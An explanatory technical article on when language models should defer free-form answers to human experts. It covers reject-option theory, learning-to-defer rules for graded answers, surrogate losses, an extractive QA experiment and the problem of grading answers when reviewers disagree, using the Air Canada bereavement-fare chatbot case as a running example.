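# Learning when language models should defer free-form answers to humans

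## What deferral means and why free-form answers change it

In machine learning, deferral means passing a question from an automated system to another answerer, usually a person, whose answer replaces the system's own. For each question put to a language model that writes free text, the user receives either the model's answer or one written by a human expert. The theory of deferral developed around systems that pick one label from a short list (tumour or no tumour, approve or decline), where an answer is simply right or wrong. Assistants in customer support and medicine answer in sentences, and much of the theory must be reworked before it applies to them.

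In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, was looking for a flight with Air Canada and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the decision in the small-claims case that followed, the chatbot's reply suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare retroactively. Here the software's answer went out. The question could also have ended with a reply from an airline employee, and employees did later give Moffatt the correct answer, which was that Air Canada did not permit retroactive applications. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. (The chatbot of 2022 may not have been a language model at all, but the choice between sending an answer and passing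 the question on is the same.)

In hindsight, deferral was the better choice. But it takes an employee's time, and an airline that deferred every fare question would spend that time even on questions its software could have answered well.

### Deferral, abstention, routing and cascades

If the chatbot had replied "I'm not sure whether you can apply after travelling," it would have abstained. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and measures it on a scale from 0 (the system returns its answer) to 1 (it refuses outright), with hedged guesses in between. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, counts both "I don't know" and replies that point out a problem with the question. Neither definition assigns the question to anyone else. Moffatt would have avoided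 a false belief but would still have needed to find out about the fare.

Abstaining and deferring make sense in different situations. Wen and colleagues give three reasons to abstain: the question has no answer, the model lacks confidence in its answer, or the question or answer conflicts with human values. Only low confidence is also a clear reason to defer. If no human or model could answer a question, the model has good reason to abstain, but deferring would waste a person's time.

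Routing and cascades choose among models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes routing as a single decision that maps each query to one model from a pool. A router might send the bereavement question to a large model and a question about baggage allowance to a small, cheap one. In a cascade, the small model first drafts an answer to the bereavement question, and a larger model tries only if the draft fails a test of adequacy. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the average cost as c₁ + D·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and large model and D is the share of questions passed on. Every question incurs c₁ because the small model always runs, even when its draft is discarded.

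Neither arrangement involves a person, but researchers use the same vocabulary for them. Gupta and colleagues speak of "deferring" to the larger model, and in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) the "expert" is also a stronger model. Such work is useful for finding out which answers are weak, because that doesn't depend on who replaces them. It is much less useful for learning what happens after the handover. Unlike a human expert, a larger model doesn't get tired or have a queue of angry customers, and it can't ring the fares department.

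Real deployments mix these arrangements. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in customer service on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, covering 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The platform first sorted chats by type. Non-standard issues went straight to a human worker, which is routing with a person as one of the possible destinations. Standardised issues, less than 10 percent of the volume, went to an AI agent supervised by a worker. If a monitoring algorithm flagged trouble, or the worker spotted it, the worker took over the chat and finished it, which is deferral in the sense used here.

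### From the reject option to learning to defer

The oldest version of the idea has no human in it, only a cost. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input, and relates the rate of errors to the rate of rejections. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, set out the reasoning for two labels. A wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and a rejection costs a fixed amount c. If the more probable label has probability p, then answering costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore reject when 1 − p ≥ c, or equivalently when p ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80 percent sure. (A value of c above one half would make no sense here, because a coin toss costs only one half.)

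One of the costs Cortes and colleagues consider is that of routing a telephone call to a customer representative. But a constant c implies that every such call costs the same, whichever representative takes it and whatever the caller is told. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) still uses this simplification, for language models that either act on a prediction or escalate to a human. Escalating has a labour cost and an error has a larger cost, and the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a human's time, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The tasks are binary, and the human's preference defines the correct answer, so the human cannot be wrong.

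Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, which later papers usually cite by its 2018 publication date, dropped that assumption and introduced the term "learning to defer". Their system has two stages. A model either predicts or passes, and when it passes, an outside decision-maker decides. The training objective adds up the losses of whoever actually decided:

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × decision-maker's loss]

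where s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it predicts. Chow's setting has the constant c where this formula has the decision-maker's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives coincide if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an oracle expert, one who is always right. Otherwise they can recommend opposite actions. Their example is a model that detects melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A rejection rule would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, say right half the time where the model is right 60 percent of the time (the figures are only illustrative), the model should predict in spite of its doubts. The experiments used partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate, so they support the logic of the method more than its performance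 with actual doctors or judges.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn the rule from records. Each training example holds the input x, the correct label Y and the label M that the expert chose. Nobody needs to know how the expert thinks or how confident the expert felt. If the only aim is to minimise errors, the optimal rule is to defer when

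P(M = Y | x) > max over y of P(Y = y | x)

The model should defer when the expert's chance of being correct on the input exceeds the probability of the most likely label. Mozannar and Sontag also defer on ties, which doesn't change the error rate. Their method treats "defer" as an extra label. Training rewards the model for the correct label on every example, and also for "defer" on examples where the expert was right.

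They also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. For example, suppose there are two groups of cases, and the classifier is so simple that it can fit only the smaller one. If the expert handles the larger group perfectly, the classifier should fit the smaller group and defer on the larger. A classifier trained without taking the expert into account is fitted to both groups at once and ends up fitting neither. Joint training therefore helps a small classifier built for one task, but the advantage mostly disappears for a firm that rents a finished language model and can adjust only the deferral rule.

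If the label probabilities on the right-hand side of the inequality are the true ones, and the expert sees exactly what the model sees, deferring cannot improve accuracy. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the expert's chance of being correct. Under these conditions it is a weighted average of the label probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. With two labels at 0.7 and 0.3, an expert who picks the first label nine times in ten is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is less than the 0.7 from always picking the first label. As Nalisnick and colleagues point out, the human wins by having extra information, like a doctor who has known the patient for years. In practice, the human can also win because a real model's probabilities are not the true ones. They can stand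 in for the true ones only so far as the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80 percent of the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence are right.

### What breaks when the answer is free text

Research on learning to defer has largely been limited to predicting labels. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) advances earlier work by letting the expert's reliability change over time, but it still tests the method on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. The rule in the inequality can't be applied to the bereavement question, which has no list of labels to take the maximum over and no fact of the matter about whether an answer is correct.

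A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, the fragments of words it generates one at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. That product shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and a hundred give about 0.006. If this number replaces the highest label probability, the system will defer long answers whether or not they are good. Gupta and colleagues describe this bias in cascades that defer to a larger model.

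A separate problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. "You must apply before you fly" and "The reduced fare is not available after travel" are, for Moffatt's purposes, the same answer. If a model spreads a probability of 0.9 evenly over ten such sentences, its most probable sentence has a probability of 0.09, so its confidence looks very low even though it is nearly certain of the answer. Wording also affects the expert's side of the inequality. An employee's reply will hardly ever match a stored reference answer word for word, so a literal test of M = Y would count almost every reply as wrong.

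Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing questions with a short final answer. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), a study of cascades, grades trivia answers by exact match after removing punctuation and articles, and mathematics answers by whether two final expressions are equivalent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models deferral from a language model to a queue of human experts, but it also scores each answer as correct or incorrect, on mathematical and medical question sets, and assumes that the experts always answer correctly. This scoring is reasonable for a sum, where the user wants the final number, but a patient who asks about chest pain needs more from a reply than one checkable item.

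Graders therefore score open-ended answers by degree. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 5 according to how many of an expert's teaching points they cover. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians, has a median of 11 criteria per example. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that covers too few of them. HealthBench lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so a mediocre answer that would earn some credit there could earn none under the ClinConsensus scheme.

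When answers are scored by degree, the value of deferring depends on how much better the expert's answer would be. If the model's answer would score 0.80 and the expert's 0.85, deferring gains 0.05, which may not justify the expert's time. If the scores are converted to right and wrong with a pass mark of 0.82, the same deferral appears to replace a wrong answer with a right one. A deferral rule for graded answers therefore has to compare expected scores instead of chances of being correct.

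An answer can also be mostly good but wrong in one place. The Air Canada chatbot's message linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which, Out-Law News reported, excluded requests made after travel. The airline argued that the link had given Moffatt the correct information. A grader who counted correct elements might have given the message partial credit, even though Moffatt acted on the one wrong sentence. This suggests passing only the doubtful part of a long answer to a human, which isn't possible when the answer is a single label.

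The system's designers also can't settle what a good answer is just by asking an expert. Physicians disagree in 22.5 percent of HealthBench cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), and the expert who receives a deferred question can be wrong.

### The parts of a working system

To decide well whether to defer Moffatt's question to a person, an airline would have needed graded past answers, a deferral signal and a decision rule in place before he asked it. A grade is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of a free-form answer. Reviewers grade past answers because nobody can review the live one in time. A deferral signal is a number that predicts the live answer's grade and is available before the reply is sent. It could be the model's own confidence or the agreement among several drafts. A threshold or a trained rule then turns the signal into a decision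 to send the answer or hand the question to a person.

Once the chatbot hands over a question, the software only partly controls the outcome. The handover determines whether the employee sees only the question, the chatbot's draft, or the whole conversation so far. On Taobao, workers took over chats partway through, when some customers were already frustrated. Measuring whether the handover helped also requires grading the employee's answer on the same scale as the model's.

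An evaluation of deferral has to measure the human's work as well as the software's. On the Taobao chats that were eligible for the AI agent, customer ratings fell substantially, but the rate at which customers came back with the same problem hardly changed, so whether quality fell on those chats depends on the measure. Across all chats, Wang and colleagues found faster service and no material change in quality, apparently because the workers, with part of their load gone, gave more attention to the chats that the AI agent never handled.

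## The rule for deferring when answers are graded

Suppose that an airline can grade any reply to a customer from 0 to 1. (How reviewers arrive at such grades is the subject of the next section.) The airline wants good replies, but it also pays for its employees' time. Define the loss from a reply as 1 minus its grade. For a question x, the airline then has two expected losses to compare:

sending the model's answer: 1 − (model's expected grade on x)

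deferring: 1 − (expert's expected grade on x) + cost of asking

The total loss is a sum over questions. As long as the choice on one question doesn't affect the loss on another, which is true while employees have time for everything that reaches them, the airline minimises the total by taking the smaller loss on each question. The system should therefore defer when

expert's expected loss + cost of asking < model's expected loss

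or, in terms of grades, when the expert's expected grade minus the cost of asking is higher than the model's expected grade.

Suppose the model's expected grade on a question about bereavement fares is 0.72, an employee's is 0.85, and the penalty for asking the employee is 0.10. Deferring is worth 0.75 after the penalty, 0.03 more than the model's answer, so the system should defer. If the model's expected grade were 0.80, the employee's would still be higher, but deferring would lose 0.05.

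The cost of asking has to be in the same units as the grade, so the airline must decide how much a better answer is worth. If a reply takes $4 of an employee's time, and the airline would pay $40 to turn a worthless reply into a perfect one, then asking costs 0.10. If it would pay only $20, asking costs 0.20. The employee's answer is then worth 0.65 after costs, which is less than the chatbot's 0.72, so the airline should send the chatbot's answer.

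Two older rules are special cases of this one. If every grade is 0 or 1 and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the rule compares the model's chance of being correct with the expert's, as Mozannar and Sontag's rule does. If the expert is always perfect, the expert's loss is zero and the system defers whenever the model's expected loss exceeds the penalty for asking, which is Chow's rule.

The expectations are conditional on the question, and much of the value of deferring comes from deciding separately for each one. Suppose the model's average of 0.72 comes from equal numbers of easy questions, on which it scores 0.95, and hard ones, on which it scores 0.49, while the employee scores 0.85 on both. Answering everything yields 0.72. Deferring everything yields 0.75 after subtracting the deferral cost of 0.10. Deferring only the hard questions yields 0.75 on those and 0.95 on the rest,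 which averages 0.85 and takes half as much staff time as deferring everything.

Of course, the airline never observes an expected grade. It observes that a reviewer gave one particular reply 0.6. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, show that this is enough. They define a model's conditional risk as its expected loss given the input, and they prove that estimating it is an ordinary regression problem: record the loss that each past answer incurred, then fit a function that predicts the loss from the input. Each input comes with a single noisy loss, but the noise averages out over similar inputs. (The regression should minimise squared error. Minimising absolute error would estimate the median, and an answer that scores 1 six times in ten and 0 otherwise has a median grade of 1.)

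When the answer is a label, a system can also estimate the expected loss by estimating the probability of each label and calculating the loss from those. Vasilyev and colleagues found that this worked better than regression. They tested a weak classifier with an average loss of 1.30 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The best estimates from label probabilities had a mean absolute error of 0.28, compared with 1.09 for the best regression. A system that writes free text has no list of labels, so it has to use regression.

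Errors close to the boundary do little harm. If the model's true expected grade in the airline example is 0.77 and the estimate is 0.72, the system defers when it shouldn't and loses 0.02.

Vasilyev and colleagues describe a rule that sends a question to the expert when the model's estimated loss exceeds a threshold. One fixed threshold is right only if the expert is equally good at every question. In the airline example, the threshold is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. But if employees' grades fall to 0.60 on itineraries that involve several airlines, the threshold for those questions should be 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. The system therefore also needs to estimate the expert's grade, which is usually harder than estimating the model's loss.

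### What a pass mark throws away

With a pass mark, the airline could use the existing methods for right and wrong answers unchanged. But a pass mark can exaggerate small gains, as in the earlier example, and it can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose that answer A always scores 0.65, perhaps because it gives a correct but incomplete account of the fare rules, while answer B scores 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The expected grades are 0.65 and 0.60, so A is better. With a pass mark of 0.7, A never passes and B passes 60 percent of the time, so B ranks first. With a pass mark of 0.6, A always passes and ranks first.

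Now let A be the model's answer and B the expert's. A has the higher expected grade, so the system should keep it even if the expert works for free. But with a pass mark of 0.7, the expert seems better by 0.6, so the system will defer at any cost below 0.6. Each of these deferrals lowers the expected grade by 0.05, and the airline also pays for the employee's time.

A pass mark also discards information that a learned rule could use. Answers graded 0.69 and 0 are both recorded as failures, although an employee could improve far more on the answer graded 0.

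In some tasks, the benefit to the user does jump at one point. For example, a booking reference with one wrong character is about as useless as one with six. The grade should then jump too, and the rule for graded answers can handle these tasks without a pass mark.

### When the average grade is the wrong aim

Answer B's failures are no worse than an empty reply, but some errors are much worse. Suppose a patient asks how much of a medicine to take. A cautious answer scores 0.80 every time. A more detailed answer scores 0.95 in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case it gives a dangerous dose and scores 0. The detailed answer has an expected grade of 0.94, so the rule as stated selects it. This is clearly wrong. It happens because the scale stops at 0, which gives a dangerous dose the same grade as a blank page.

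The rule can stay the same if the loss changes. For example, an ordinary shortfall could still have a loss of 1 minus the grade, while a dangerous dose has a loss of 20. The detailed answer then has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the cautious one. If a pharmacist's expected loss on such questions is 0.05 and asking adds 0.10, deferring has a total expected loss of 0.15, which is lower than that of either answer.

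Somebody still has to choose the number 20, and that is a judgement about harm which data on past answers cannot settle. The probability of the harmful error is also hard to learn. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a set of 500 graded answers has about a 61 percent chance of containing none, and a regression fitted to a set with no dangerous answers has no evidence of the danger. For questions like these, it may be safer to defer the whole category, whatever the estimated grade.

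### Deferral with any bounded loss

The theory for losses of this kind comes from work on predicting numbers. In a regression problem, such as predicting a house price, a prediction is off by more or less, and "right or wrong" is seldom a useful description. The method of treating "defer" as one more label fails here, because there is no finite list of labels to add it to. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, train a separate deferral function instead. On a question x with correct value y, the system incurs

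L(h(x), y) if it keeps the model's prediction h(x)

L(g(x), y) + α if it defers to an expert whose prediction is g(x)

where α is a base cost for consulting that expert. There can be several experts, each with a different base cost. With one expert, and with 1 minus the grade in place of L, choosing the smaller expected value gives the rule at the start of this section.

L can be any bounded loss, meaning no single error can have a loss above some fixed maximum. A dangerous dose may have a loss of 20 or 2,000, but not an infinite loss.

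The framework as written covers numerical answers, so it doesn't cover a reply about bereavement fares. But once the model is fixed, the deferral decision depends only on the losses, which can come from a reviewer's grades just as well as from squared distances.

Mao and colleagues tested their methods on public data about airfoils, housing and concrete. The model was linear, and neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers served as the experts. On the airfoil data, the linear model alone had a mean squared error of 23.35. The error fell to 18.98 when the model could defer to one network, 13.16 with two and 8.53 with three. This is good evidence that the deferral function can find the better predictor for each input. It is weak evidence about deferring to human experts, who don't give the same answer every time.

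### Training the model and the rule together or separately

Those error figures come from one-stage training, which fits the model and the deferral function together. In two-stage training, developers train the model in the usual way, then freeze it and train only the deferral function.

Mao and colleagues ran both versions, with and without base costs. One-stage training had the lower error in 14 of 18 comparisons, although most of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gap was between errors of 104 and 115, on the concrete data with a single network to defer to. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate over the two stages. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, gives the same general reason as Mozannar and Sontag, that a model trained first can't benefit from knowing which cases it will later pass on.

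For large language models, two-stage training is still the obvious choice, and for a firm that rents its model it is often the only one. Even a firm that could afford to retrain its model might not want to specialise it around the strengths of one support team when it does many other jobs. The deferral function, by contrast, can be tiny. If the team changes, the firm can retrain that function and leave the language model alone. (It will also have to retrain if the provider updates the language model, because the recorded losses then describe a model that is no longer in use.)

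*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) is an early study of rejecting generated text. The task is decontextualization, which means editing a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense alone. The text model stays fixed, and only a rule for rejecting its outputs is trained. The evaluation uses 2,000 hand-labelled examples. According to the paper, the existing guarantees for joint training don't carry over to a fixed model, so two-stage methods need their own proofs.

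In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), the trained model is one of the experts, so the second stage chooses among fixed experts, each with an error rate and a price.

A firm could skip the second round of training and put a threshold on the model's confidence. Mao (2025) reports in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued this is generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible classifier. A separate function can detect questions where the model is confident but wrong.

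### A loss that training can minimise

The deferral function r gives each question a score, and the system defers when r ≥ 0. On a single question, the loss is

l if r < 0

c if r ≥ 0

where l is the loss of the model's answer and c is the full cost of deferring, with the expert's loss included. In the airline example, c is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

This loss jumps when r crosses 0 and is flat everywhere else. Neural networks learn by small adjustments in whichever direction reduces the loss, and on a flat stretch there is no such direction. A surrogate loss puts a slope where the jump was. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, use

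l·φ(r) + c·φ(−r)

They apply the formula to each token of an answer in turn, but it also works for whole answers. A common choice for φ is the logistic loss, φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which is large when z is very negative and shrinks towards 0 as z grows.

Raising r makes the term l·φ(r) smaller and the term c·φ(−r) larger. The first effect is stronger when l is large, so questions that the model answers badly push r up, towards deferring. The second is stronger when c is large, so questions push r down if the expert answers them badly or the expert's time is expensive.

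With the logistic loss, the two pushes balance at

r = log(l / c)

At a model grade of 0.72, l is 0.28 and r is log(0.28 / 0.25), about 0.11. This is positive, so the system defers. At a model grade of 0.80, l is 0.20 and r is about −0.22, so the system returns the model's answer. In general, r is positive exactly when l is greater than c, which is the rule derived earlier.

In training, l and c are the losses that the answers actually incurred, and these vary. This variation does no harm because the surrogate only multiplies by l and c, so their averages over many similar questions determine the balance. The method can therefore use grades as readily as zeros and ones.

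Only the sign of r can be read in this way. If l is 0.02 and c is 0.01, then r is 0.69, six times its value in the airline example, although deferring gains only 0.01 where it previously gained 0.03. The score reflects the ratio of the losses, while the benefit of deferring is their difference. A firm that ranked questions by r to decide which of them deserved scarce staff time would get the order wrong. (Anyone who compares papers should also check the sign convention. Mao and colleagues use the same surrogate for a single expert, but with r ≤ 0 meaning defer.)

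### What Bayes consistency guarantees

The formula r = log(l / c) assumes that training can set the score on each question freely. Proofs of a property called Bayes consistency rely on a similar assumption. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, whenever its average value approaches the lowest that any function could reach, the average deferral loss also approaches its own lowest value. Rayan and Tewari prove this for their surrogate with a fixed model. In principle, then, minimising the surrogate with enough data and a flexible enough function gives the best possible rule.

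Rayan and Tewari note that Bayes consistency holds only in the limit of infinite data. Real training uses finite data and a restricted family of functions, so their bound on the remaining error has two parts, one from having too few examples and one from restricting the functions.

The restricted family causes a further problem. A small network can't represent every possible rule, and among the rules it can represent, the one with the lowest surrogate loss need not have the lowest deferral loss. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) look for surrogates that also have realizable consistency, which means that if some rule in the family makes no errors, minimising the surrogate finds a rule that makes no errors. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks this property, although it is Bayes-consistent.

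A stronger type of guarantee bounds the shortfall in deferral loss by the shortfall in surrogate loss for a given family of rules, and it holds without taking a limit. The regression paper proves bounds of this type, which loosen when rare harms are given heavy weight. With one expert, a fixed model and the logistic surrogate, the bound grows with the square root of the largest possible model loss plus the largest possible deferral cost. If the maximum model loss rises from 1 to 20, as it did for the dangerous dose, the bound becomes more than four times as loose for the same shortfall in surrogate loss.

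Training can also go wrong before it reaches the minimum. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses one-stage methods that score labels and experts in a single list. The standard version weights each example by 1 plus the number of experts who got it right, so an example that six of eight experts got right counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Such examples tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the questions where the choice between model and expert matters least. One published fix rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts. Both methods can have these problems even if they are consistent. The paper proposes a method with separate outputs for the labels and for each expert, which improved on a standalone classifier on all three real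 datasets in the comparison.

No version of consistency corrects for wrong grades or for a change in the questions customers ask after launch. In either case, training will find a rule that works well on the training data but may not work well for the airline.

### A test on extractive question answering

*Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) applies two-stage deferral to extractive question answering, in which the system must find where the answer starts and ends in a given passage. This task lies between choosing a label and writing freely.

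They train two deferral rules, one for the start position and one for the end. For each position, the main model's cost is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The cost of another answerer is

α·error + β

where error is 1 or 0, α sets how much that answerer's errors matter and β is the price of a consultation. With α = 1, β = 0.10 and an error rate of 15 percent, the expected cost is 0.25, the same as in the airline example. With α = 0 the errors drop out of the formula, and the answerer becomes an oracle expert that still costs something to consult.

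The best rule again picks the answerer with the lowest expected cost. Since there can be more than two answerers, the surrogate weights each one by the sum of the others' costs, so training raises an answerer's score most on questions where the rest do badly. The system then adds each answerer's start and end scores, and the answerer with the highest total supplies the whole answer. Choosing an answerer separately for the start and the end could combine one model's start with another's end.

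Adding the two costs gives a crude grade, with half credit for one correct boundary. The evaluation uses exact match, which gives credit only when both boundaries are right. The two measures can disagree, which is a small instance of the pass-mark problem. For example, an answerer that always finds the start and never the end has the same error cost as one that gets both right half the time and both wrong otherwise, but their exact-match scores are 0 and 50 percent.

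The main model was Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model meant for phones and similar devices. It could defer to two versions of ALBERT, which the team had trained specifically for this task. The deferral function had 4.39 million parameters, about 0.35 percent of the main model's size. SQuAD v1 and v2 and TriviaQA are standard question sets, and SQuAD v2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The table gives each model's exact-match score when it answers every question alone, and its computation for a text of 384 tokens.

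| Model | SQuAD v1 | SQuAD v2 | TriviaQA | Computation (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (main model) | 49.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 374 |
| ALBERT-Base (receives deferred questions) | 84.2 | 77.1 | 86.6 | 33 |
| ALBERT-XXL (receives deferred questions) | 89.4 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 928 |
| Llama-3-8B (for comparison) | 67.8 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 2,680 |

On all three question sets, the learned rule had a much lower deferral loss than random assignment at every consultation cost tested. As consultation costs rose, the rule moved questions to lower-cost models and exact match declined gradually. Montreuil and colleagues also report at least four times the efficiency of running Llama-3-8B on the device, with comparable accuracy.

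The rule responds to costs as the theory predicts, but it is less clear how hard the decision was. ALBERT-Base beats the main model by 34 to 45 points and needs less than a tenth of the computation. Sending it every question would already work well, so random assignment is a weak baseline by comparison. The reason to keep Llama is that it can do other things and is already on the device. Deferring to a human expert is a harder choice because the expert is more expensive on every question and better on only some.

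A separate experiment on SQuAD v1 is closer to that choice, with ALBERT-Base as the model and ALBERT-XXL as the only alternative. When consultation was free, the learned rule and three existing routers all scored 84.2, the same as ALBERT-Base alone, although always deferring would have scored about 89. At a consultation cost of 0.25, the learned rule achieved 12.16 units of exact match per unit of cost, against about 3.4 for the routers, and at a cost of 0.5 it achieved 3.04 against 1.68. These ratios favour the learned rule, but a system can achieve a high ratio by hardly ever deferring. Comparing the methods on the grade minus the cost would have been more informative, because that is what the rule in this section maximises.

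Free-form replies have no start and end positions to score separately. For them, a system would need one loss for the whole answer, such as 1 minus its grade, and one deferral function. (Handing over only part of a reply is also possible, but requires a different set-up.)

Every answerer in these experiments was a model. The theory also allows human annotators, since it needs only a record of what each answerer said and whether it was correct. In practice, that record would be hard to collect from people, because the training procedure uses every answerer's response to every training question, and SQuAD v1 has more than 100,000 questions. ALBERT can answer them all with little compute, but an airline could hardly ask its staff to write 100,000 extra replies.

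## Grading an answer when reviewers disagree

A deferral rule is learned from graded past replies. The grades can come from reviewers, a program that compares the replies with stored reference answers, or a judge model (a language model that grades answers). These methods often grade the same reply differently, and reviewers often disagree with each other.

### One reply, several grades

Suppose the reference answer to Moffatt's question is "You must apply for the fare before you travel," and a chatbot writes "No, you have to request the reduced fare before you fly." The reply is right, but an exact-match test scores it 0 because the wording differs.

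A word-overlap score is less strict. The reply has 11 words and the reference has 9, and they share five ("you" twice, "the", "fare" and "before"). Token F1, which combines the fractions 5/11 and 5/9, is 0.50. ROUGE-L, which counts only shared words that come in the same order, is also 0.50. The reply "You can apply for the fare after you travel" contains the mistake that misled Moffatt, but it shares seven of its nine words with the reference and scores 0.78 on both measures.

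Tests of equivalent meaning are meant to avoid this. Some convert each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. This gives credit for paraphrases, but it can also give credit to a sentence on the same subject that says the opposite. Others use a judge model to check whether the reply agrees with the reference.

A rubric lists what a good answer contains and how much each part is worth. Suppose the airline's rubric awards three points for stating that applications must come before travel, one for explaining how to apply, and one for acknowledging the death. The table shows the grades each method should produce if the grader applies it correctly.

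| Method | "No, you have to request the reduced fare before you fly" | "You can apply for the fare after you travel" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 or ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Same meaning as the reference | 1 | 0 |
| Rubric | 0.60 | 0 |

A human reviewer without a rubric might give the first reply 0.8, on the grounds that it answers what the customer asked.

Studies of deferral signals often count an answer as correct if its overlap score reaches a threshold. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists published thresholds for ROUGE scores that range from 0.1 to 1.0. Both replies in the table count as correct at a threshold of 0.3, but only the wrong one does at 0.6.

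Santilli and colleagues also compared seven automatic graders with human labels on 450 answers, and judge models agreed with the humans best. ROUGE-L in its usual form favoured short answers. This is a particular problem for deferral because signals based on the probability of a whole answer also penalise length, so they can seem to predict errors when both the signal and the grader are partly measuring length. Answer length alone competed well with real signals under graders based on overlap or text similarity, but came last under judge models.

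Few researchers check for such problems. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91 percent used automatic grading, but only 23 percent of those compared the automatic grades with human ones. In tests that Ilia and Aziz ran, a poor grader could make the best of seven signals look like one of the worst. On one set of trivia questions, the best signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one 92 percent of the time when humans graded the answers. Even good automatic graders lowered that figure by 11 points on average. An airline that used such grades to choose its signal could easily discard the best one.

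*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher can also raise a favoured signal's ranking by choosing the grader. These studies mostly concern short factual answers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that long answers are substantially harder to judge for correctness, although its check used one human evaluator and 50 pairs of answers per dataset.

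### Why reviewers disagree

All these comparisons treat human grades as the standard, but human graders disagree for several reasons. One is that they make mistakes. A reviewer on the fiftieth reply of the afternoon may read "before you fly" as "after you fly" and give a correct reply 0, but would withdraw the grade if a colleague pointed out the error.

Other disagreements come from ambiguity in the question. "Can I still get the bereavement fare?" could come from a customer who has booked but not yet flown, or from one who is already home. "Yes" may be right for the first customer and wrong for the second, so two careful reviewers who picture different customers will give opposite grades.

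Reviewers who interpret a question the same way and make no errors can also disagree because they want different things from a reply. For example, one might think a grieving customer needs two kind sentences, while another wants the full list of required documents.

Mistakes seem to explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between model answers. They disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. People disagree even about handwritten digits. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six new annotations per image for a sample of MNIST, a standard set of digits. The majority label differed from the original on only about 3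 percent of the images, but annotators disagreed with each other on about 40 percent.

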